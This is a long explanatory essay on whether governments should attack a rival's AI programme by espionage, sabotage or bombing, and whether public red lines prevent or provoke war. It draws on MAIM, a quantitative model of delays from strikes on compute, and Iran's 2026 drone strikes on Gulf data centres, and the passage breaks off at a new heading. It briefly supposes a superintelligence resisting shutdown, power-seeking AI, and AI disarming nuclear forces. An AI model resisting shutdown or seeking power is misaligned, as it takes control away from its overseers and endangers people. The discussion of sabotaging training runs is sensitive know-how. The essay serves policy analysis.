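# Using force to stop a rival's AI development, and whether declared red lines prevent or provoke war

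## The question and the terms needed to follow it

A government that believed a rival was months away from building superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, would have to decide whether to attack the rival's AI programme. If it was willing to attack, it would also have to decide whether to tell the rival beforehand what would trigger an attack. Both decisions are hard, especially because the two leading countries in AI development, the United States and China, have nuclear weapons.

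Strategists who want governments to be ready for such an attack fear that the rival will build superintelligence and use it to dominate everyone else, or that the rival will lose control of it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) treats loss of control as the new danger in an otherwise familiar kind of arms race, since a system much cleverer than its makers might pursue goals that nobody meant to give it and resist being shut down. A government that fears only domination by a rival has no reason to object to its own country's laboratories, but fear of losing control gives it reason to worry about every programme, including its own.

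People disagree about whether to announce what would trigger an attack. Some hold that a clear public line prevents war because the rival knows where to stop. Others reply that a rival that knows when to expect an attack has a reason to strike first, hide its work or speed it up.

Nobody knows how soon the choice might arise. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave AI a 50% chance of outperforming humans on nearly all tasks by 2047. Forecasts have since moved considerably earlier. Croxton's *‘I was seriously wrong’* (November 2026) reported that some experts thought superintelligence might arrive as soon as 2027. Most of these forecasts include an earlier stage, artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches human performance across a wide range of tasks.

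According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military* (2026), the American and Chinese presidents agreed in September to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". An American official who talks about "SI" may therefore mean AI in general, but in the debate over force "super intelligence" keeps its narrower meaning.

### What an AI programme consists of

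A frontier AI programme builds the most capable models of its day, and much of it is heavy industry. Its largest input is compute, the chips and processing power that train and run AI models. Training a frontier model takes at least tens of thousands of specialised chips working in sync for weeks or months. Companies keep the chips in data centres, large buildings with their own cooling plant, fibre links and electrical substations. The biggest sites can draw as much power as a city. Rendall and colleagues note that a large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan.

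The rest of the programme is much easier to move. It consists of the researchers and engineers who design the training runs and fix them when they go wrong, and the model weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model. A model with a trillion weights, each stored in two bytes, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. So a bomb could wreck a building that took years to plan and construct while a copy of the weights produced there survived in another city.

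At the end of 2026 the United States is ahead of China in AI, most clearly in chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called China's own chip industry "probably many years behind" and said that Nvidia's second-tier H200 was the best chip China could buy under licence (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). President Trump made the broader claim to reporters that his country leads "by a lot" (Al Jazeera, *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026).

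Both men were describing their own side's position, and neither offered a measurement. But if they are even roughly right, China has the more obvious reason to fear a rival's breakthrough. The decision whether to bomb a rival's data centre could fall to Beijing as easily as to Washington. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines the possibility that America's adversaries will come to see its progress in AI as a threat they must stop. However, Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear bent on reaching superintelligence first.

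### Why a lead of months might matter

The argument that a few months' lead in AI could be worth a war, though it hardly would be in an ordinary technology, rests on automated AI research, which AI systems do with little or no human work. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), sets out the sequence. One group automates its research first. Its systems then design better systems, which do the next round of research faster. There is a lot of room for this to continue because chip production and algorithms could each improve many times over. With a large enough lead, the group can interfere with its rivals' AI work while it builds an economic, then an industrial and finally a military advantage.

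A hypothetical example shows how the gap would grow. Suppose two countries advance at the same speed, one three months ahead of the other, and automating research makes progress ten times faster. Three months after the leader automates, the follower reaches the same point, but the leader has by then made thirty months' worth of progress at the old pace. Its lead in capability has grown tenfold. Its lead in time is still three months, because if the follower now speeds up by the same factor, it will reach the leader's current position in another three months. To win outright, the leader must either keep accelerating its research or turn its temporary superiority into something lasting before the follower catches up.

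A decisive advantage is a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on all others, including nuclear powers. *Demonstrating Restraint* adds that the state would have to be able to hold this position indefinitely, and calls the technical possibility deeply uncertain, with good reason. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces in ways that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Other analysts expect spies to make any lead short-lived. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, points out in *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) that a state would still have to convert AGI into wealth and power, and might fail.

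However, a government can be wrong about any of this and still act on it. Rendall and colleagues observe that fear of a disarming first strike, even if unjustified, could make states quick to attack in a crisis.

### Kinds of attack

A *preventive attack* is meant to stop a threat that may arise later. Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 is the standard example, since Iraq had no bomb and was not about to get one. A state launches a *preemptive strike* because it believes the other side is about to attack. The usual textbook example is Israel's raid on Egyptian airfields in June 1967, though historians still argue over whether Egypt was about to attack.

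Two more terms describe the means of an attack rather than the reason for it. *Sabotage* is covert or deniable damage to a rival's programme, by cyber or physical means. For example, the Stuxnet computer worm, which most analysts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges while their operators looked for a mechanical fault. A *kinetic strike* uses bombs, missiles or drones, as Iran's strikes on data centres did. A preventive attack can take either form.

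The difference between prevention and preemption matters here because one confrontation could contain both. Suppose that Washington concludes that a Chinese laboratory will automate its research within six months. China is not about to attack anybody, so an American strike on the laboratory's data centres would be preventive. Now suppose that Beijing learns the strike is coming, perhaps from a spy, perhaps from the movement of bombers, or perhaps because Washington has publicly stated what would trigger it and the laboratory is about to do that very thing. If Beijing hits the bombers first, its strike is preemptive. (Swap the two capitals and nothing in the reasoning changes.)

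Many international lawyers accept that a state may use force against an imminent attack, but far fewer accept force against a danger that might develop next year. The country threatened with a preventive strike could therefore have a better legal case for shooting first than the country considering the strike. It would also have only hours to decide if it expected bombers that night, while a government considering prevention has weeks or months to think, negotiate and check its intelligence.

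### Kinds of threat

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, President Kennedy announced that the United States would treat any nuclear missile launched from Cuba against a country in the Western Hemisphere as a Soviet attack, and would retaliate in full against the Soviet Union. This was a *red line*, a stated limit with a threatened response if the other side crosses it. It was meant as *deterrence*, persuading a rival not to begin something. Kennedy threatened punishment, but a state can also deter an act by making it futile, for instance by burying its missiles so deep that a first strike would fail.

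Kennedy also demanded that the Soviet Union take its missiles out of Cuba. This was *compellence*, the use of threats to make a rival stop or undo something it is already doing. *Credibility* is how far the target believes that a threat would be carried out. American bombers flying on alert around the clock made Kennedy's threat easier to believe. Kennedy also promised not to invade Cuba if the missiles left. This was *assurance*, a believable promise that a rival who complies will not be attacked anyway.

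A threat against an AI programme could be compellence or deterrence, depending on what it demands. Demanding that laboratories stop work already under way would be compellence, while demanding that they never take a particular next step would be deterrence, provided that both governments could recognise the step. Assurance is also difficult, because a country that halts its programme at a rival's demand has to trust that the rival will neither attack it nor use the pause to get ahead.

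### Three questions that run together

People arguing about red lines in AI often mix up three decisions a government must make: whether it is willing to use force, whether to say so, and how precisely to say it.

A state can be willing to use force without announcing a red line, as Israel was when it destroyed a Syrian reactor in 2007. It did not publicly admit to the raid until 2018. A state can also bluff by announcing a line it does not intend to enforce. A government that does intend to act can state its line in a sentence ("we will not accept a rival's bid for superintelligence") or in a technical annex with numbers.

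Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless, as software research does. Yet they also think either might risk nuclear war, as the United States did over Cuba, if the alternative was a rival's decisive advantage, especially if the rival's AI was visibly and rapidly improving itself. *Demonstrating Restraint* likewise allows that a state could accept the risk of nuclear escalation to protect its sovereignty. Some strategists go further and expect mutual fear of sabotage to hold every power back, a condition they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

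*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from researchers, makes the case for declaring the threat of force openly. One of its articles provides for "Protective Actions" against a state that tries to build superintelligence, with narrowly targeted airstrikes as a last resort after diplomacy has failed. According to the notes to the draft, similar agreements often leave such threats implicit, but there are two reasons to spell this one out. States respond better to incentives they can see, and a written rule can also limit when force is acceptable, which makes it harder to abuse. If a government keeps its conditions for using force secret, other states can't see any limits it has set on itself.

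A precise red line can miss the danger it is meant to mark. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, found its participants divided over red lines for automated research. The lines they discussed could trigger a large response from developers as well as governments, so the study is not specifically about military threats, but the same problem applies to them. "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the real danger, one participant said. If the line were a certain score on a benchmark, a standard test of AI ability, a laboratory might pass it with no runaway progress in sight, or be far into runaway progress with a model it had never given the test. A vaguer line would cover the danger better but leave the rival unsure where it lay.

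An answer to one of the three questions does not settle the others. If no technical threshold corresponds to the danger, that is an argument against precise lines, but a general warning could still make sense. Even if announcing a line invites a first strike, a government could still prepare quietly to act. The only firm link is that the answer to the first question affects the second, because any red line declared by a government unwilling to use force would be a bluff.

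### Whether any government has declared a line

As of 6 December 2026, no government appears to have publicly declared a red line, backed by force, on AI development. This is based on a limited check of news and policy sources, which could have missed a less prominent statement or one in a less accessible language. The finding does not cover private warnings.

The two leading governments have announced talks. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported in September that a joint "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November. According to Bessent, Trump and Xi also agreed at their November meeting in Shenzhen that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. This agreement limits the use of AI in war but not its development, and Bessent mentioned no penalty for breaking it.

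Trump has meanwhile said that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes". American policy may become more definite in early 2027. Wasinger and Yang (2026) write in *Trump's Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense* that a task force under the Director of National Intelligence has 120 days to recommend what role the federal government should play in AI, reportedly including how it should respond to AI incidents.

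## What an attack on a rival's AI programme could achieve

A government can try to hold back a rival's AI programme without bombing it, by spying on it, sabotaging it covertly or attacking its computers openly. Jacob Stokes, who wrote the CNAS report on AGI, described a similar range of options at an online event in September 2026. The Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞 reported in *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項 胡錫進警告：真打就反擊美本土* (2026) that he included strikes on Chinese data centres and conceded that such options could drag the two countries into full-scale war. His written report makes the milder recommendation that Washington run a scenario exercise to find out what would lead it to act against a Chinese AGI project and by what means.

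### From espionage to bombing

Espionage can narrow the gap with a rival, though it does not slow the rival down. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, thinks that China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to, and that theft could keep it competitive even if its own industry fell behind. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report from the consultancy Gladstone AI, calls all the American frontier laboratories "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", with the Chinese Communist Party having people or access inside them. A successful theft may never be discovered. Spying also supplies the evidence a government would want before doing anything more drastic. IAPS expects American security to be too weak to stop China from following technical developments inside American projects.

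Covert sabotage delays the rival, though nobody has a good estimate of how long. Training runs fail for many innocent reasons, so a saboteur can hope that the victim will blame a fault, as the operators of Iran's centrifuges did with Stuxnet. Laboratories save copies of a model as it trains, so after an obvious failure they lose only the work done since the last good copy. A subtle failure that goes unnoticed for months would set them back much further.

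An open cyberattack that shut down a data centre would be noticed at once, even if the attacker denied responsibility. The outage would last until the operators repaired or replaced whatever had failed, which could be quick if only software was damaged. Such attacks also get harder to repeat. Victims fix the flaw that let the attacker in once they find it, and after a few attacks companies would probably disconnect their most sensitive machines from outside networks and vet their staff more thoroughly.

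*Against racing to AGI* (2025) concludes that sabotage might hinder the most advanced systems for a while but would be unlikely to halt AI progress permanently. It also points out that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, a government that wanted to threaten them would be left with only missiles, the most dangerous option.

Kinetic strikes destroy equipment and buildings that can take years to replace, and no government could keep a large one secret. The reaction to Stokes gives some idea of the likely response. Hu Xijin, a former editor of the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, wrote that China should treat an attack on its data centres as a declaration of war and retaliate against American bases, data centres and the American mainland. Hu does not speak for the Chinese government, and he said he wanted to deter a war. But an American president weighing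 a strike would have to assume that some people in Beijing agree with Hu.

### A model of how much time bombing buys

*Can the U.S. and China Deny AI?* (2026) models quantitatively how far kinetic strikes would set each country back. "Deny" here means preventing the rival from ever reaching superintelligence, rather than delaying it. The model covers only attacks on compute and the factories that supply it.

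The basic unit of the analysis is effective compute, which combines the number and quality of a country's chips with the efficiency of its algorithms. It is written E = C × A, where C is physical compute and A is algorithmic efficiency. If a new algorithm needs half as many calculations to train an equally good model, effective compute doubles even with the same chips.

The calculation first fixes how much effective compute is needed to reach two milestones used by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group: an AI system better than the best human AI researchers, and superintelligence. It then projects how much physical compute each country will have. The figure for global growth comes from a forecast by the researcher Romeo Dean, and the division between countries and sites is based largely on data from the research group Epoch AI. China's share of the world's compute falls from about 14%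 to 9% by the date of the attack, because the calculation assumes that the United States will have partly closed off legal imports, smuggling and remote access to chips abroad.

A model of software progress, also from the AI Futures Project, supplies A. More compute lets a laboratory run more experiments and more AI researchers, so A grows faster when C is larger. The model is run once with all of C and once without the part the attack destroys, and the delay is the difference between the dates at which the country reaches the milestone. Bombing chips therefore reduces C and also slows the growth of A, but it can't undo algorithmic progress that has already happened.

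**Minimal attacks** hit either the largest data centres or the chip supply chain, but not both. Destroying between 50% and 90% of a country's existing compute has little effect, because the country is adding so much more each year. Suppose, for illustration, that a country's compute triples annually, from 100 units today to 300 in a year and 900 in two. If an attack destroys 90 units but chip deliveries continue as planned, the country is back to 100 after about seven months. It has 210 units instead of 300 after a year, and 810 instead of 900 after two years, a shortfall of 10%.

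Attacking the chip factories instead works much better if it is done early, before the rival has installed most of the chips it needs. Very few plants make and package the most advanced chips, and losing them would probably remove more than 90% of new compute for years. The longest delay from attacking factories is nearly ten times the longest from attacking data centres alone.

**Medium attacks** hit both data centres and factories. This hardly increases the longest possible delay, but the attack can come later and still be effective, because a country that has lost its installed chips depends more on new ones, which it can no longer get.

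**Maximal attacks** go on indefinitely. The attacker destroys 90% of existing compute and then 90% of whatever comes online each month. The delays are much longer, but the attacker has to keep fighting a war for as long as it wants the delay to last, and it would be hard to negotiate peace while the attacks continue.

Overall, the model gives a delay of roughly one to five years. For an attack in the last year before superintelligence, no scenario produced a delay of more than three years. The author concludes that a country determined to keep going would eventually succeed. *Against racing to AGI* takes a similar view. *Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a halt to superintelligence research, also doubts that sabotage can prevent progress.

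### What the defender can do about it

These figures get worse for the attacker if the defending government takes over the surviving chips. Before an attack, a country's compute is spread among many companies, most of which use it to serve customers. Under the model's assumptions, the government gives the leading laboratory nine-tenths of both the surviving compute and any built afterwards, and the laboratory uses all of it for AI research.

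Some invented numbers show why this matters so much. Say the country has 100 units of compute. The leading laboratory owns 20 of them and uses half of those for research, so 10 units are doing the work that worries the rival. An attack destroys 90 units. The government gives the laboratory nine of the ten that are left, and research continues with nine units instead of ten. If the attack had destroyed only half the country's compute, pooling would have left the laboratory with 45 units for research, more than four times what it had before. (It would still miss out on some of the growth it had been expecting.)

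In the model, pooling compute in the same month as a medium attack nearly cancels out the attack's effect. After an attack on the supply chain alone, pooling can leave the leading laboratory with more compute than it would have had in peacetime. A Chinese blockade of Taiwan, for instance, might frighten Washington into ordering laboratories to pool their compute when it otherwise would not have.

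China may pool its compute even without an attack. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), predicts that Beijing will build clusters of 100,000 chips or more so that at least one Chinese laboratory can nearly match the Americans. If China had already done this before an attack, it would have less to gain from pooling afterwards, and more of its best chips would be in one place.

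### The assumptions behind the numbers

The model's most important assumption is that the defender's government would pay whatever it takes to keep construction on its original schedule. The author accepts that, in reality, investors and insurers would be reluctant to fund or insure billion-dollar buildings that a foreign air force had started to bomb. If the government didn't make up the money, the delay would be longer than the model's estimate.

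The result also depends on automated AI research speeding up software progress as much as the AI Futures Project expects. If progress needs much more hardware than the project expects, losing the hardware will do more damage. Pooling chips may also be harder than it looks. A government order is not enough to turn different kinds of chips in different cities into a single training cluster, and a laboratory that stops serving customers loses their revenue.

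All of these suggest that the model could understate the delay. But it also assumes that the attack destroys a stated percentage of compute, and does not calculate whether any air force could do that. The author estimates that an attacker would have to hit several dozen sites, some with several buildings each, on the territory of a nuclear power. That seems to me a bigger problem than an error of a year in the estimated delay.

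China has a stronger motive than the United States to attack its rival's AI programme, because it is behind, but it is less able to do so. It would have more sites to destroy, and its forces are less able to operate across an ocean. Damaging the supply chain behind American chips would also cut off chips that China itself buys or smuggles.

### The timing problem

An attacker gets the longest delay by striking early, while there are few sites to hit and most of the rival's future chips have yet to be made. But at that point there is little evidence that the rival is close to anything dangerous, so the attacker's leaders would be risking a nuclear war over a forecast. If they wait until spies or public demonstrations show that the rival is about to automate its research, they will have a much better case for acting, but most of the necessary chips will be in place and the delay will be shorter.

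An attacker who waits until a rival has automated its AI research would probably gain much less time by destroying its chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that a tenfold advantage in compute is worth about one to two years at the ordinary pace of progress. Destroying 90% of a country's chips is a tenfold reduction, so it might set that country back one to two years if the attacker could make the loss last. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* gives a median guess that effective compute would grow about a millionfold in the first year after a company fully automated its AI research. A millionfold is six successive factors of ten, so each would take about two months.

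Two months underestimates the delay, because the loss of chips would also slow the automated research. Even with this effect included, the delay in the delay model is no more than three years for an attack in the final year. But the comparison shows why the same bombs would cause a shorter delay later on.

A government can't solve the problem by resolving to strike early, because it doesn't know when superintelligence will arrive. An attack today would already be late if superintelligence is a year away, but if it is twenty years away, the attack would start a war over a danger that might have been dealt with another way.

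### The Iranian strikes on Gulf data centres

Iran has already shown that data centres can be hit. On 1 March 2026, during its war with the United States and Israel, Iranian drones damaged three Gulf facilities belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing to companies and governments. Drones struck two sites in the United Arab Emirates directly, and another damaged a site in Bahrain by landing nearby. According to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), Iranian state media said that Iran targeted the Bahrain site because it supported American military and intelligence operations.

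The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and the water used against the fires ruined more equipment. Tuoi Tre News reported that the authorities eventually cut power to a cluster of Amazon data centres after a fire. Cloud companies usually protect their customers by dividing each region into zones that can take over from one another. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that this failed because two of the three zones in the Emirates went down together and one in Bahrain was impaired, while the standard backup plans allowed only for a local fire or power cut.

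While Amazon repaired the buildings, it used software to restore what it could, starting with core services, according to ThaiCERT's *Drone Attacks on AWS Data Centers in the Middle East Disrupt Cloud* (2026). Two months later, on 30 April, the company said that restoring its operations in the two countries would take several more months and that it had suspended billing there, according to Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months* (2026). Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* (2026) estimated that full recovery could take nearly half a year. The initial raid may not have caused all of the delay, since Tom's Hardware's *Amazon’s Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks* reported that Iran had hit the company's Gulf sites several times.

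How governments have responded is less clear. Defense.info cites an American defence law that directs the Pentagon to set up a committee on adversaries' AI and on risks to infrastructure. It also cites a Pentagon strategy that treats computing power as a resource for fighting wars, but this dates from January, before the strikes. Military analysts have taken notice, and Vogt and Kollars (2026), in *Data Center Warfare*, expect the largest AI campuses to become high-value targets in future wars.

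The attacks show that fairly cheap weapons can put large commercial data centres out of action for months. The sites will be difficult to protect. Brookings lists reinforced or underground buildings, jamming and air defences as options, but warns that they are expensive and may fail against a long campaign by swarms of cheap drones, or against attacks on the power supply.

Iran's strikes don't show that it or anyone else could have stopped the American AI programme. They hit three cloud sites in two small countries, and the laboratories that build frontier models do most of their work elsewhere. The sites did not include the giant AI data centres that the Trump administration agreed in May 2025 to have built in the Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which Brookings still describes as plans. Iran was also already at war with the United States, so its strikes provide little evidence of how Washington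 or Beijing would react if a nuclear-armed rival bombed data centres on American or Chinese soil in peacetime.

### What a delay is worth

TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an article by the strategists who proposed MAIM, argues that a Chinese project on the verge of superintelligence would threaten the United States whether or not Beijing could control the system. That may be so, but the value of delaying the project depends heavily on whether the attacker fears that Beijing would control the system or that it would fail to.

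Suppose a rival would reach superintelligence in 2030 and the attacker in 2031. If an attack delays the rival by three years and leaves the attacker's own programme untouched, the attacker still gets there in 2031, but the rival not until 2033. The attack has turned a one-year deficit into a two-year lead, which is an excellent result for a state that fears domination, at least if it survives the retaliation.

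A state that fears loss of control has gained one year, because the first superintelligence now arrives in 2031 instead of 2030. If the attacker had already been ahead, as the United States probably is, the attack would have gained no time, because the attacker's own system would still arrive first, on the original date. To gain the full three years, the attacker would also have to hold back its own programme, which a government that has just gone to war over AI seems unlikely to do.

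The time gained would also be hard to use well. A state that fears domination could spend it catching up, making its nuclear forces harder to disarm, or bargaining for inspections. But if the rival still won, the attack would have given it a strong reason to be ruthless. A state that fears loss of control needs the time for safety research, preferably in every country with a frontier programme. The paper that presents the delay model predicts that a bombed country would instead move its AI work into dispersed, hardened sites under military or intelligence control, and concentrate on building systems powerful enough to defeat the attacker.

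## Whether a nation should be willing to use force

Bombing a rival's data centres would probably delay its AI programme by a few years at most, and could start a nuclear war. Some strategists think a government should be ready to do it anyway. Others would go no further than sabotage, or would use force only to uphold a ban that applied to every country.

### Who wants governments to be ready

The best-known proposal is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state should fear a rival's bid for superintelligence whether or not the rival could control the result. They therefore expect great powers to stop one another by force. According to IAPS, the means they have in mind are cyberattacks on data centres and, if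 necessary, physical attacks on chips and power supplies.

They call this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War stalemate in which each superpower could still destroy the other after absorbing a first strike. They think MAIM already exists, because AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage, and that governments can only make it more or less stable. To make it more stable, they recommend clear escalation ladders, mutual inspections, and data centres built far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. They also want states to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and to use AI to strengthen their own economies and armed forces.

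MAIM is meant to be mutual, which is easy to forget when the discussion is about bombing China. It is hard for the United States to accept as the country in the lead, because American officials would have to accept that China can sabotage American laboratories and that this makes the world safer.

Wildeford and his co-author Oscar Delaney reject the comparison with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power can wait until missiles have landed and still retaliate, so it doesn't have to guess what its enemy is about to do. Under MAIM, a state has to act before its rival succeeds and judge from outside how far a software project has progressed. Wildeford and Delaney think the race could produce confrontations more dangerous than the Cuban missile crisis, with weapons that may be more powerful and rules that are much less clear.

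In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, call for force for a different purpose. They want countries to enforce an international ban on building superintelligence against anyone who breaks it, by bombing if necessary. Yudkowsky had already written in 2023, without singling out China, that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Since he and Soares expect any superintelligence built with present methods to kill everyone, it makes no difference to them who builds it. Their proposal also avoids a weakness of one-sided attacks, which gain little time for safety research if the attacker's own laboratories carry on.

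The AI Futures Project's "Plan B" describes a one-sided campaign in which the United States sabotages Chinese AI development, whereas MAIM is supposed to restrain both countries. The same group published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026, which Rendall and colleagues list among the proposals for international restrictions. Judging by the titles, the group seems to prefer Plan A.

### The CNAS report and how people read it

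Jacob Stokes's August 2026 report for CNAS is more cautious than its reputation suggests. Stokes assumes for the sake of argument that AGI is coming, without predicting it, and traces US-China relations through four phases, from both countries pursuing AGI to both having it. One of the report's nine recommendations is an exercise to test when and how Washington might intervene. Others include diplomatic channels with China, better tracking of AI progress, and preparations to copy or steal Chinese AGI if China gets there first.

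According to *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026), Stokes writes that a country that had fallen behind could try to sabotage the leader's systems by infiltration or cyberattack. He writes that a cyberattack might not provoke large-scale retaliation, and that conventional munitions can destroy data centres. He also calls strikes the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war, according to the French article *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps*. At an online event in September, he said that the Pentagon and the National Security Agency should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such measures.

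Press coverage lost some of this caution. The headline of Collins (2026), *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, presented bombing as Stokes's advice. Wilkins joked that Stokes's idea was to "simply bomb their data centers to smithereens", and wrongly wrote that the report assumes AGI is inevitable. The Star's headline, *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026), was more accurate, since Stokes did want Washington to consider strikes, including before China had AGI.

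The arms analyst William Hartung, of the Project on Government Oversight in Washington, did not dispute the reporting but objected to the idea itself, calling it the height of recklessness to hit data centres over how China might or might not use them in future. 华侨网's *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026) acknowledged that a think tank does not make American policy, but complained that discussing military strikes publicly would by itself poison the atmosphere. Studying an attack is very different from being willing to carry one out, but foreigners who read about the study may see little distinction. Hu Xijin, for example, threatened to hit the American mainland in response to a think-tank event.

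### The case for willingness

None of these writers sets out the whole case for a unilateral attack in one place, but it needs four premises:

1. A rival's superintelligence would threaten the nation's survival, because the rival would either use it to dominate others or lose control of it.
2. Nothing milder than force would stop the rival in time.
3. Force would buy something worth having.
4. The expected cost of war is lower than the expected cost of letting the rival go ahead.

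**The threat to survival.** Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made one of the few specific claims about how superintelligence could defeat a nuclear power. As an article in Lawfare describes it, AI systems would use sensors to find the enemy's nuclear weapons and billions of tiny drones to disable them. The only country left with a nuclear arsenal could then demand tribute from the others or annex them.

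But the attack would have to work almost perfectly. Outside analysts estimate that China has about 600 warheads. A first strike that destroyed 99% of them would leave six, which could kill millions of people. The essay *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that AGI might find a leader the best possible gamble, but it would still be a gamble. The essay finds a large AI advantage most plausible in cyberwarfare, though no cyberattack has yet disabled a whole society, even in Ukraine. In his contribution to RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Fearon takes scepticism about disarming strikes further, asking how anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that by hypothesis we cannot conceive of.

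Hendrycks and Adam Khoja reply in AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that governments will act in self-preservation once a rival gets close. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has described advanced AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and Hendrycks and Khoja point out that these could be military geniuses. Rendall and colleagues answer Fearon more directly, arguing that a threat that is hard to conceive of need not be improbable. They suggest that when we speculate about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power, we may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

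That is a good reason not to rule the danger out, but a much weaker reason to go to war, because if nobody can foresee what superintelligence could do, nobody can be confident that it would defeat a nuclear deterrent. Delaney, writing for IAPS, breaks the argument for MAIM into three claims and gives the first, which concerns this fear of a rival's superintelligence, a probability of about 70%. If each of the three claims were 70% likely given the ones before it, the probability that all three are true would be about a third (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.34).

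Loss of control supports the same premise even if the rival has no wish to dominate anyone. In the 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. They also quote Rose Hadshar, who reviewed the evidence and found it hard to be extremely confident either that such AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. But the attacker's own laboratories pose the same danger, so Yudkowsky and Soares use this as an argument for stopping everyone.

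In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States make itself resilient enough to ride out the arrival of AGI, as an alternative to both racing and attacking. A country that can survive a rival reaching AGI first has less reason to attack that rival. Frelinger and Mueller take inspiration from the developments that steadied the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War.

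Advocates of force may also overestimate how much there is to stop. Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thinks people linked to the United States have almost entirely constructed the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues note that technology companies do much of the lobbying, and that the US government has repeatedly loosened its controls on selling chips to China. If China is not racing, the obvious milder alternative to force is to avoid giving it a reason to start.

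An advocate of force can answer that China's intentions might change in a month, while building resilience or negotiating a treaty takes years. If automated research led to superintelligence within a year, neither would be ready. This is a fair point, but it supports keeping force in reserve more than using it. Force also shares some of the alternatives' weaknesses. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware eventually, which would defeat both a treaty that restricts large data centres and a bombing campaign against them.

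If the delay model is right, an attack would set a rival back only a few years. Hendrycks and Khoja think a credible threat could achieve far more without an attack. Frontier data centres are too big and too hot to put underground easily, and most laboratories have poor security. A rival that knows it is this vulnerable may not make a bid.

Whether threatening force would deter a rival from building superintelligence depends on what the rival expects. Suppose it expects that bombing would delay its project by two years, and that holding back would mean never getting superintelligence. If the delay were the only penalty, the rival should go ahead. To deter it, the attacker would have to threaten something worse, such as indefinite bombing or a wider war, and convince the rival that the attacker would accept the consequences. The shorter the delay that sabotage can cause, the more deterrence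 depends on threatening a large war.

**The risk of war.** In an invented example, a rival's programme has a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe, and an attack would reduce this to 15% but carry a 10% chance of nuclear war. The government would be adding ten percentage points of nuclear risk to remove five points of AI risk, so attacking makes sense only if it believes the AI catastrophe would be more than twice as bad as the nuclear war. If the attack instead cut the AI risk from 50% to 25%, with the same chance of nuclear war, it would make sense even if the AI catastrophe were only half as bad.

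Someone who expects human extinction can accept the first gamble, because a nuclear war would probably leave survivors. Someone who fears Chinese domination might well refuse it, because most people would not consider losing their independence twice as bad as losing most of their cities. Neither has a reliable way to estimate the probabilities, and small changes in them reverse the answer.

Governments have taken such gambles before. After the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy reportedly put the odds that it would have led to war at between one in three and even. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" could lead officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI because they couldn't bear to fall behind. It could also lead them to accept a double-digit risk of nuclear war. Rendall and colleagues think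 policymakers are, for now, more likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which lowers the risk of a preventive war but also makes them less alert to the danger of losing control.

The timing problem also makes the premises hard to satisfy together, because an attack would accomplish the most while milder measures still have time to work.

### Why a state might attack a rival that means no harm

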